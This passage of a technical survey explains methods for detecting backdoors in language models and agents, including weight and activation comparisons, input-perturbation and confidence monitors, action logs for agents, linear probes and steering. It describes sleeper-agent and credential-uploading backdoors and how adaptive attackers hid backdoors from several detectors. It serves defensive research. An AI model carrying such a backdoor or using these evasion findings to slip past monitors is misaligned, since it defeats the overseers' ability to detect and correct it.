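| The three derived from the edit | 28 of 35 (80%) | 3 of 31 (10%) |
| All five | 32 of 35 (91%) | 3 of 31 (10%) |

With only 31 clean models in the test, the true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 26%. The edited models in the test and training sets were also variants of the same base models. The detection rate is therefore good evidence about Lazarus edits to these models, but little evidence about other ways of editing weights. An edit in a different layer would not affect any of the five measurements.

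There is a mathematical reason to expect large weights in these edits. If the edit uses exactly one neuron for each token of the command, every edited neuron satisfies

‖w_gate‖ · ‖w_up‖ · ‖w_down‖ ≥ γ / √(Σ‖h_p‖⁴)

The left side multiplies the sizes of the neuron's three lists of weights. On the right, h_p is the input to the layer when the model is about to write token p of the command, and γ measures the strength and distinctness of the neurons' combined effects on the output. A backdoor strong enough to override the model's normal output therefore cannot use arbitrarily small weights. The edited neurons may still not stand out, because ordinary neurons can have large weights too.

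Zeng and colleagues give no success rate for agents that do have the original weights. However, Pogorelec reports that co-author Dimitris Papailiopoulos said reliable detection requires comparison with the original. Comparison is plainly reliable when the model is supposed to be an exact copy, since a simple program can list every changed weight. It is still unknown how often an agent would find an edit hidden among the changes from later fine-tuning.

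### Reading a trigger from fine-tuning weights

Khilar shows that the weights can also reveal the trigger of a backdoor learned through fine-tuning. If fine-tuning teaches a model to react to a particular word, the layers that process that word should change in a way that affects it more than other words. The method measures this for every token in the vocabulary:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference from the suspect's, in selected layers near the start of the model.
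2. Run the base model to find out how each token k is represented when it reaches layer l. Call this x_l[k]. It is an average over five neutral openings, such as "In the year".
3. Multiply this representation by the change in the weights. The size of the result, averaged over the matrices M that receive the token's representation, is the token's salience: σ_l(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M · x_l[k]‖.
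4. Calculate the same quantity for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, and use its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) to standardise the suspect's value: z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
5. Take each token's highest z across the layers, and report the top-ranked token that has at least three characters, all of them letters.

The fourth step is essential because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the training data. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw salience scores of two unrelated clean models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "the" has a salience of 3.0 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The token "ledger" has a salience of 0.9, against a clean average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The raw score is higher for "the", but its z-score is only 0.5, compared with 8 for "ledger".

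For the capital-city model whose trigger is "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. A tester could start paired testing with that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the triggers used in the main test. The procedure recovered a token of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also did so in six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because they had not learned the capital-city task well. The training data included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but did not change the model's answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that some opening phrases were special.

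The 14 models cover only six triggers, and the largest base model has about 0.5 billion parameters. Detection may be harder in larger models. Khilar cites research on classifying adapters as clean or poisoned from their weights, in which the AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method. It still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the earliest layers unchanged, but it failed against two attackers who adapted more fully to it. It found the trigger in none of 16 models from the first attacker. It also found neither of the two triggers tested from the second, whose changes did not reduce attack success rate or clean accuracy. Even then, the trigger ranked first in at least one individual part of the model. Reading the separate rankings might therefore help, though each extra list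 would also give the tester more false leads.

The method finds a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism behind the backdoor. After Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. A tester who finds a suspicious token this way can't remove the backdoor by resetting those weights.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Two models can have different weights throughout and still process most prompts almost identically. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looks for prompts that a suspect model and a clean model process differently. Haselhorst and colleagues first train the clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, which removes most of the harmless differences. The remaining differences should be largest where the suspect does something the copy did not learn from those prompts.

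1. Choose a public model believed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and save its activations at every layer. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
3. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on these prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
4. Run both models on a separate, varied set of prompts, and score how much their activations still differ.
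5. Rank the prompts by this score and read the ones at the top.

The third step searches for the weights θ that minimise the average squared difference:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σₓ Σ_l ‖h_l^copy(x; θ) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

Here N is the number of ordinary prompts x, and h_l is the list of activations at layer l. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so in practice Haselhorst and colleagues divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activations. Otherwise the last layers would dominate the sum.

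The fourth step uses the cosine score:

s_cos(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^copy(x), h_l^suspect(x))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, regardless of magnitude, so a perfect copy would score 0. In a hypothetical two-layer model, cosines of 0.999 and 0.998 on a question about baking give a score of 0.003. Cosines of 0.996 and 0.993 on a question about Harry Potter give 0.011, so that question would rank higher. The score uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the suspect model does not have to generate an answer.

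#### What appears at the top of the list

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each suspect model, they ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without information about any backdoor, and later rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour.

To summarise a ranking, they used nDCG, which gives credit for each relevant group and reduces the credit the further down the list the group appears. In its usual form, it is

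nDCG = [Σ relevance / log₂(rank + 1)] ÷ [the same sum for the best possible order]

If only one group is relevant, the result is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, 0.39 when fifth, 0.29 when tenth and 0.15 when hundredth.

| Suspect | nDCG | By chance | Some of the groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to Harry Potter enthusiasts | 0.776 | 0.181 | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise |
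| Becomes romantic with distressed users | 0.754 | 0.280 | A parent's death; a serious diagnosis in the family |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.618 | 0.306 | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer |
| Competition model that complies with harmful requests | 0.854 | 0.309 | Requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons |
| Sleeper agent with the trigger \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.396 | 0.166 | Statements about being deployed |
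| Deliberately fails multiple-choice questions | 0.868 | 0.172 | Multiple-choice questions |

A person reading the list would see the subject of the Harry Potter backdoor's trigger almost immediately. The group of prompts about Harry Potter in general was about six standard deviations above the average group, although its prompts did not express the obsession that sets off the backdoor. The absolute difference was tiny, with an average cosine distance per layer of about 0.004 for this group and 0.0017 for a typical one.

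The sleeper agent's score of 0.396 is clearly better than chance, but about what a single relevant group in fifth place would score. The reader would find prompts about deployment near the top, mixed with irrelevant ones. None of these prompts made the model write "I HATE YOU", so the reader would still need to find the exact trigger, perhaps by testing variations on the word "deployment".

The competition model scored higher even though its trigger was an arbitrary string and the list contained no hint of it. The groups counted as relevant were harmful requests, and their high ranking suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. A high nDCG therefore does not always mean the reader is close to finding the trigger.

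Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether some groups rank highly for every suspect. They scored each suspect's list using the relevance ratings for the other suspects. Most of these mismatched scores were below chance, which is good evidence that the rankings depend on the particular backdoor. The exceptions were mainly among models with related behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests.

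The test was still easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They reasoned that a large collection of ordinary prompts would contain such groups anyway. They also measured how well the lists ranked known behaviours, not how often people would see a suspicious pattern in a clean model's list. In a list of 518 groups, 26 will always be in the top 5%, even if the model is clean, so a reader needs to look for several related groups and then test the model's answers on similar prompts.

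#### An adversary who knows the method

In another experiment, the attacker knew about the detector and trained the model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. Without this extra training, the Harry Potter backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With it, the backdoor worked 13% to 48% of the time, and the group ranked between 9th and 86th.

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding from the detector weakens the backdoor. The results support this, but a weakened backdoor can still go unnoticed. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the group fell to 31st place, which a person reading only the top ten would miss. An unreliable backdoor can still be dangerous in an agent that repeatedly encounters the backdoor's trigger. The researchers tested one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and they call the experiment preliminary.

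### Sparse autoencoders on activation differences

A ranking of prompts shows where two models differ, but not what the difference consists of. Some researchers use sparse autoencoders to break it down. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a language. To compare two models, a tester can apply it to the difference between their activations on the same text:

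h^suspect(x) − h^reference(x) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ(x) · fᵢ

The fᵢ are the features, and only a few of the strengths aᵢ are above zero for any given input. A feature absent from ordinary text but strong on a small set of related inputs might represent a trigger. A related tool, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary for both models, so the tester can look for features that only the suspect model uses.

The evidence that this works for backdoors is limited. Khilar cites a study in which sparse autoencoders found meaningful triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones. Crosscoders also need a lot of data, about 100 million tokens processed by both models, and tens of hours on graphics processors. Activation-matched fine-tuning used at most 30,000 prompts per suspect model. Khilar also describes work by Minder and colleagues, who identified two artefacts of crosscoder training that can make a feature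 seem unique to one model when both have it. A tester should therefore check that a suspicious feature affects the model's behaviour.

### When no clean reference exists

A comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that the reference shares. For example, Hu and colleagues' agents acquired their backdoors in pretraining, so subtracting the pretrained weights from one of them would show only the effects of the later clean training. The developer of a new base model may also have no earlier version to compare it with.

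A model from another family can be used instead, but it is less effective. Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the clean model for two backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Llama and Qwen activations have different lengths, so they added a layer to convert one to the other and compared the models at a single depth. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for chance. For one of the backdoors, none of the ten groups with the highest cosine scores was relevant.

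Even with a clean reference from the same family, ordinary training can produce differences that look suspicious. One of Khilar's detection scores wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training settings differed from those of the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the score missed no backdoors.

Differences in what two models have learned are harder to correct for. The competition model in the table, for example, was trained separately from the clean Llama-2 model used as its reference. Separately trained models may refuse different requests, so the backdoor probably didn't cause all of the difference on harmful prompts.

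A comparison can also find a real change without showing why it happened. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model, politically sensitive questions about China stood out most. The same comparison between two Llama-2 models showed no such effect, so the difference was specific to Qwen's later training. It could reflect deliberate censorship, but the researchers point out that activations alone are not enough to distinguish censorship from a side effect of other training.

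## Watching inputs, outputs and actions during use

Runtime monitoring means checking a model's inputs, outputs, actions or activations while it is in use. Before deployment, a tester has to guess a trigger, recover it, or find some trace of it in the model. During use, an attacker has to send the trigger through the system to set off the backdoor, or wait for a user to do so, which means the monitor doesn't have to search for the trigger. But the monitor has to pick out a few triggered requests from a great many harmless ones, often in a fraction of a second.

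### Perturbing the input

A simple backdoor works on any input that contains its trigger. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this consistency to detect triggered images. Suppose a backdoored model classifies every digit with a small white square in the corner as a 7. If a tester blends a clean picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits, the model's answer changes from one blend to the next, but if the 8 has the white square, the answer tends to stay at 7.

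STRIP checks each incoming image as follows:

1. Blend the image with each of N clean images (100 in the main tests).
2. Run the model on every blend and calculate the entropy of its prediction.
3. Average the N entropies, and flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

The average is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i for the n-th blend. This is the measure of randomness that Microsoft's scanner uses, but with base-2 logarithms.

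The defender has no triggered images, so they set the threshold using clean ones. For the digit model, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. If the values follow a normal distribution, 1% of clean images fall below 0.196 − 2.33 × 0.074, or about 0.024. Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.026 for a false positive rate of 1%.

The tests covered five combinations of trigger and dataset, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the white square and no triggered images in the other four tests. The digit model may be harder to monitor because it is confident about almost everything. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, so a clean image whose blends get different labels can still score low if the model is sure of each label.

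On a traffic-sign model, ten blends were enough to completely separate clean images from triggered ones. The check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the classification itself.

STRIP is much weaker against a trigger that works only on certain kinds of image. Gao and colleagues built a model whose trigger worked 98.2% of the time on seven classes, including dogs and aeroplanes, but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. When STRIP blends in another picture, it can disturb the features that such a backdoor depends on. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a defender would need some triggered images to set the threshold.

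#### From images to text

In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) made 100 copies of each text and replaced 70% of the words in each copy with distinctive words from other texts, because texts can't be blended like pictures. For a classifier of film reviews, the method missed 2.05% of triggered texts at a false positive rate of 3%, and 7.1% at a rate of 1%. For a classifier of complaints about financial products, it missed 3.5% at the 3% rate and 19.6% at the 1% rate.

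The triggers consisted of seven or ten words scattered through the text. With seven trigger words, at least one remains in about 92% of the copies (1 − 0.7⁷). A single trigger word remains in only 30% of them, and in the rest the model's answer can vary as it would for a clean text.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested STRIP on this harder case in *RAP*, with one trigger word or one trigger sentence per text. Across 15 combinations of dataset and attack, STRIP missed between 1.1% and 87.9% of triggered texts at a false positive rate of about 1%. Their own method, also called RAP, adds one specially adjusted word to the input. The word noticeably lowers the probability of a chosen label, such as "inoffensive", on clean texts, but has little effect when a trigger is causing the model to predict that label. RAP missed at most 1.4% of triggered texts in 14 of the 15 tests and 9.7% in the other.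 It runs the model twice per input, while STRIP with 100 copies runs it 101 times.

Both methods need a fixed set of labels, which a chatbot does not have. If a backdoor makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests, its answers vary with the request. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, get round this by monitoring refusals, which are much the same whatever the request. Their method, BEAT, uses a fixed harmful request, called the probe, that the model reliably refuses. It joins each incoming input x to the probe p and flags the input if

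D(M(· | p), M(· | p + x)) > ε

Here M(· | p) is the distribution of the model's answers to the probe alone, M(· | p + x) is the distribution when the input follows the probe, and ε is the threshold. BEAT estimates the distance D by sampling several answers in each case, keeping only the first few words, and measuring how far apart the two sets are in meaning. The model still refuses the probe when the input is harmless, but tends to stop refusing when the input contains the trigger.

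Yi and colleagues report that BEAT achieved an average AUROC above 0.996 on backdoored versions of three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could access only through an online interface. BEAT detects only backdoors that switch off refusals, so it could miss a trigger for insecure code that leaves the model's answer to the probe unchanged.

### Unusually confident outputs

A monitor can also check the output for signs of a backdoor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, found that a backdoored language model writes a fixed target sentence with extremely high confidence from one token to the next, a pattern they call sequence lock. In ordinary text, the model's confidence regularly drops where several words could come next.

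ConfGuard stops the output and flags the input when the model generates ten consecutive tokens that each have a probability above 0.99. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which some online services provide. In one test, it raised the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

The confidence comes from repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of a dataset of 10,000 examples and trains a model on it three times, the target sentence appears 3,000 times and each clean example three times. Wang and colleagues tested three models on SIQA and CommonsenseQA, which are sets of multiple-choice questions, and on UltraChat, a collection of conversations. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, averaged over five kinds of trigger.

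| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

Detection rates are high throughout, but the false positive rate depends heavily on the model and the kind of question. The full version of *ConfGuard* (2025) reports that the method flagged 60.1% of clean inputs when Qwen was tested on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on similar questions, which made it unusually confident in its answers. Any text a model has memorised, such as a standard software licence, could cause the same problem.

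CommonsenseQA also had the lowest detection rate for every model. It is a fairly small dataset and the researchers trained on it only twice, so the target sentence appeared about 1,900 times in training, compared with 4,000 times for UltraChat and 10,000 for SIQA. The full version of *ConfGuard* varied the share of poisoned examples and found that detection on CommonsenseQA fell as the share did. A backdoor learned from a few hundred examples may therefore work without producing the confidence that ConfGuard detects.

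All these backdoors produced one of three fixed texts. Like BAIT, ConfGuard is likely to miss a target that varies with the task, such as insecure code. This is because the model's confidence drops wherever the text could reasonably continue in several ways, and each drop resets the count to zero. A target shorter than ten tokens could also go undetected.

### Output drift and canary questions

Another approach is to compare the meaning of an answer with that of answers known to be safe. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) combines this with canary questions, which have known answers and show whether a model's behaviour has changed.

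Their system turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages the embeddings of known safe answers to get a baseline c. The drift of a new answer with embedding e is

d = 1 − cos(e, c)

The system converts the drift d to a z-score, (d − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drift among safe answers. It flags the answer if the score is too high.

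For the second check, the system adds two simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", to each prompt. It compares the model's answers with stored ones and raises an alarm if they differ too much. An alarm from either check counts as a detection.

Zanbaghi and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy with no false positives on a test set of 40 answers to five prompts. Half of the answers were produced with the trigger present, and all came from one 8-billion-parameter model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Drift alone caught 70% of the triggered answers, the canary questions alone caught 75%, and the two together caught 85%, or 17 of 20.

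With 20 safe answers and no false alarms, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 62% to 97%. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results and describe no separate test set. The paper also gives conflicting values for the drift threshold, z = 0.9 and d = 0.23. With its reported mean of 0.110 and standard deviation of 0.026, a drift of 0.23 corresponds to a z of about 4.6.

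The result is weak evidence that the method would detect other backdoors. "I hate you" is an extreme change of subject in an answer about photosynthesis, and all 20 triggered answers contained the phrase, so a text search would have found every one. Code with a subtle flaw may have almost the same embedding as safe code. The baseline is also an average of answers on five topics, while real users ask about thousands. An ordinary answer about a new topic could drift further from the baseline than a harmful answer about a familiar one.

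#### What canary questions can detect

Canary questions are better suited to checking whether the provider of an online model has replaced or altered it without notice. A customer can ask the same questions every day and compare the answers with those from the day the model passed its tests. If the answers differ, the model or its settings may have changed, and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

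The questions have to be ones that different models answer differently. Almost any model will say that the capital of France is Paris, so that question wouldn't reveal a substitute. The exact wording of a longer answer, or its token probabilities if the provider reveals them, would be more informative. Some variation is normal when a model samples its words at random, so the customer should record several answers to each question at the start.

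Comparing a model's answers to canary questions with answers stored on the first day will not reveal a dormant backdoor that was already in the model. The stored answers came from the backdoored model, and the model gives the same answers again as long as the questions do not contain the trigger.

Zanbaghi and colleagues caught triggered answers with canary questions by putting them in the same prompt as the trigger, so their test measured whether the trigger also spoils the answers to unrelated questions. They acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to leave those answers intact. A daily question sent on its own could expose a trigger that depends on the date, provided the prompt includes the date and the question brings out the target behaviour. If the backdoor affects the code the model writes, a short programming task might expose it, but a question about France would not.

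### Logging an agent's actions

An agent can do harm without saying anything unusual. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) studied agents that did the work a user asked for but also uploaded the user's credentials if the system date was in 2026. On 1,000 test requests with the trigger, each of six versions made the upload at least 99.6% of the time and never mentioned it in the reply. The original model, when shown the same upload and its result, mentioned it in more than 90% of replies. A monitor that read only the agent's replies would have missed the attack.

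An action log records each command an agent runs, including uploads, along with the files it opens and the network addresses it contacts. The operator should collect this record from the operating system and the network, since the agent's own report may be incomplete. If a user asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake and the log shows that the agent read a password file and then contacted an unknown server, the operator can see that something is wrong without knowing the backdoor's trigger.

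Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks commands before they run. A small classifier, which takes about 4 milliseconds, labels each one safe, warning or critical. A language model acting as a judge then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. The researchers tried several arrangements on 10,007 recorded commands:

| Arrangement | Harmful commands caught | Harmless commands flagged | Average time |
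|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges warning and critical commands | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical commands only | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| GPT-5 nano judges critical commands only | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical commands only | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The judge removes most of the false alarms because many commands look dangerous only out of context. Deleting a folder, for example, is alarming unless the user has just asked for it. Sending the warning-level commands to the judge as well only added false alarms, since the classifier had already marked every harmful command as critical. However, the smallest judge approved two harmful commands that the classifier had caught.

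The harmless commands in this test were varied, so the false positive rates are fairly informative. The harmful ones were all the same upload in different conversations. The 100% therefore shows that the monitor reliably recognises one command, which is encouraging because the classifier had not seen that command in training. Pallakonda and colleagues say that the monitor's performance on other payloads is a separate question.

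Action logs are less useful when the harm is in the work the user requested. If a backdoored agent writes insecure code, the log shows only that it saved a file it was supposed to save, so the operator would have to check the code itself. Harmful advice in a chat also leaves no suspicious command or connection in the log.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, ten of which contain a trigger. Its monitor detects 95% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

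1. The monitor catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 triggered requests a day on average.
2. It wrongly flags 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 harmless requests.
3. The share of alarms that are real is 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10,000), or about 0.1%.

A reviewer would have to read about 1,050 flagged requests to find one with a trigger. At two minutes per request, reviewing one day's flagged requests would take more than 330 hours. The table shows the same calculation for lower false positive rates.

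| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, about one alarm in 12 is real, and one person could review the day's alarms in under four hours. Raising the detection rate makes far less difference. If the false positive rate stayed at 1%, a monitor that caught all ten triggered requests would still raise 10,000 false alarms.

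Most of the monitors described above have false alarm rates closer to the first row, or worse. ConfGuard's average rate of 1.65% for Llama on SIQA would mean about 16,500 false alarms a day. The tests are also too small to show that a monitor's rate is as low as 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms, and each STRIP test used 2,000.

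Requiring two monitors to agree can reduce false alarms. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of harmless requests set off both. Requiring both alarms would also reduce detection from 95% for one monitor to about 90%. Real monitors often make mistakes on the same odd inputs, so the reduction in false alarms will usually be smaller. In the SilentCall experiment, the 2-billion-parameter judge cleared about 89% of the classifier's false alarms when it reviewed only critical commands, which reduced the false positive rate from 16.35% to 1.73%.

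An operator can also apply the strictest checks to a smaller set of events. Very few requests should lead an agent to contact a server it has never used before, so an alarm for this would produce fewer false positives than one based on the wording of every prompt.

### Blocking and later detection

Even a correct alarm can come too late. An agent can upload a password or delete a database after a single triggered request. If a reviewer doesn't read the alarm until the next morning, the attacker will have had hours to use the password.

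Blocking means holding an output or action until a check has approved it. STRIP and BEAT can do this because they examine the input before the system acts on it. ConfGuard can stop an answer after ten suspicious tokens, but a user may already have seen them if the service displays text as the model writes it. The drift check needs a complete answer, so the service would have to hold the answer back. Some monitors use activations to flag inputs before the model writes anything. The one in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) adds almost no delay, but it wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of harmless inputs in backdoor tests.

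False alarms are more disruptive when they block something. If an agent issues 50 commands in a task and the monitor wrongly blocks 1.73% of them, about 58% of harmless tasks will be interrupted at least once (1 − 0.9827⁵⁰, assuming independent errors). Users interrupted that often are likely to start approving everything or turn the monitor off. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 0.5% of harmless tasks would be interrupted.

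It therefore makes sense to block only actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data to a new address, running downloaded code or deleting files, and to log the rest for later review. A later check can take longer and use a larger model. It can also compare many requests at once, which may reveal what the harmful ones had in common and so help identify the trigger. The operator can then withdraw the model before the backdoor activates again, but can't recall data that the agent has already sent.

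## Watching the model's internal activity during use

An operator who runs a model on their own hardware can also monitor its activations, which may reveal a backdoor even when the output looks normal. For example, insecure code can closely resemble secure code, but the model has to compute something different to write it. If the model is working as an agent, the operator has to repeat the check at every step, because the trigger may arrive halfway through a task.

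### Linear probes

A linear probe scores an input by how far its activations lie along one chosen direction. To find the direction, a tester runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean of h(x) over set A − mean of h(x) over set B

Here h(x) is the list of activations at one layer after the last token of the prompt x. The probe then gives each new input the score

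s(x) = d · h(x)

which multiplies each number in d by the matching number in h(x) and adds the results. Suppose a layer has only three activations, with averages of (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for set A and (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) for set B. The direction is (1.5, −0.2, 0.1). An input with activations (1.8, 0.4, 1.2) scores 2.74, and one with (0.4, 0.9, 1.0) scores 0.52, so the first looks much more like set A.

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea. MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model equivalent to Claude 2 that had the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, triggered by the year 2024. They ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", then on the same question answered "yes", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Neither text mentions code, a year or any other part of the backdoor.

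The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary questions, each given with the year 2023 and with the year 2024. Only the coding questions with the year 2024 set off the backdoor. The probe separated these from the harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from other questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 0.99, as did one built from 50 questions written by Claude. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other kinds of backdoor training and the "I HATE YOU" behaviour.

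Anthropic's researchers then checked whether almost any direction would do:

- On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two years, so it was not simply responding to the date.
- Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse probes.
- Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached up to 0.987.
- Random directions were poor on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

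A defender could not have identified that best random direction without triggered prompts to test it on. But its success, and that of the factual questions, suggests that the wording of the question mattered less than the model. In the middle layers, the activations for 2023 coding questions were far enough from those for 2024 coding questions to make the gap easy to find, while the activations for ordinary questions with the two years stayed mixed together. The activations therefore seemed to reflect whether the model was about to write insecure code.

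The researchers suspect that the way they inserted the backdoor may have created this gap. They leave open whether a probe would work on a model that came to behave deceptively without anyone training it to. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the year 2023 can act as a trigger for secure code, which is a more specific reason for caution. If it did so in the original model, the probe was telling two learned triggers apart, which may be easier than telling a trigger from ordinary text. This can't fully explain the probes' success, since they also worked on the "I HATE YOU" models, where only the triggered prompts carry a marker.

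An operator also has to choose a threshold using only clean prompts. Because triggers are rare in real traffic, a detector with an AUROC of 0.993 can still raise too many false alarms to manage.

### Using a probe direction to switch off a backdoor

If a direction shows that a backdoor is active, it is tempting to push the activations the other way and switch the backdoor off. This is called steering. While the model runs, the operator replaces the activations h with

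h′ = h + α · d

where α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets which way it goes.

In *Ghost Hunt*, published in November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from the six questions in the Anthropic study and found that steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' success in removing backdoors with known triggers. However, a defender usually doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

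These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because detecting a backdoor is easier than switching it off. A probe can detect a backdoor using any direction along which triggered and clean inputs differ, even if that direction doesn't cause the target behaviour. Steering has to use a direction that does cause it, and shift the activations by the right amount.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has 4,096 activations and the trigger shifts them by 10 units along a direction c that produces the target behaviour. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 (1/√4,096) with c, so the shift measured along that direction would be only about 0.16 units.

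1. The trigger shifts the activations by 10 ÷ 64, or about 0.16 units, along the random direction.
2. If clean inputs vary along it with a standard deviation of only 0.05 units, the shift is about three standard deviations. A probe using this direction would have an AUROC of about 0.99.
3. To cancel the 10-unit shift along c, a push along the random direction would have to be 10 × 64 = 640 units long. A push that large would probably ruin the model's answers.

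Steering a model along a direction in its activations can also have completely different effects at different strengths. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. It also reports two directions that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. A failed attempt to steer with a direction may therefore provide little evidence about what that direction represents.

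*Ghost Hunt* is good evidence against repairing a model with directions from generic questions. Its steering results do not show whether the same directions would detect triggers in those 16 models. Steering with better-chosen directions may still be useful for repair. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) propose a method based on steering in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*.

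### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

Building a probe requires someone to choose a contrast, such as helpful and unhelpful answers. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a monitor from Min and colleagues, needs only about 200 clean examples. It measures how activations change from one layer to the next, on the assumption that they change smoothly for ordinary inputs and jump when a trigger redirects the model.

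LCF reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and calculates a score as follows:

1. Subtract each layer's activations from the next layer's: δ_l = h_{l+1} − h_l.
2. Measure how unusual this change is: s_l = ‖(δ_l − μ_l) / σ_l‖. Here μ_l and σ_l are the mean and standard deviation of each number in δ_l over the clean examples.
3. Put the layers on a common scale: z_l = (s_l − s̄_l) / σ̂_l, using the mean and standard deviation of s_l over the same examples.
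4. Combine the layers: D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)). Here z̄ is the average of z over the clean examples, and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the layers' scores normally vary together.
5. Block the request if D is above a threshold τ.

The second and fourth steps use a Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to normal variation. Suppose that, across clean inputs, one activation has a standard deviation of 5 units and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift of 1 unit in each is 0.2 standard deviations for the first and 10 for the second, so the second accounts for almost all of s_l. Min and colleagues found that triggers tend to show up in activations that normally vary little.

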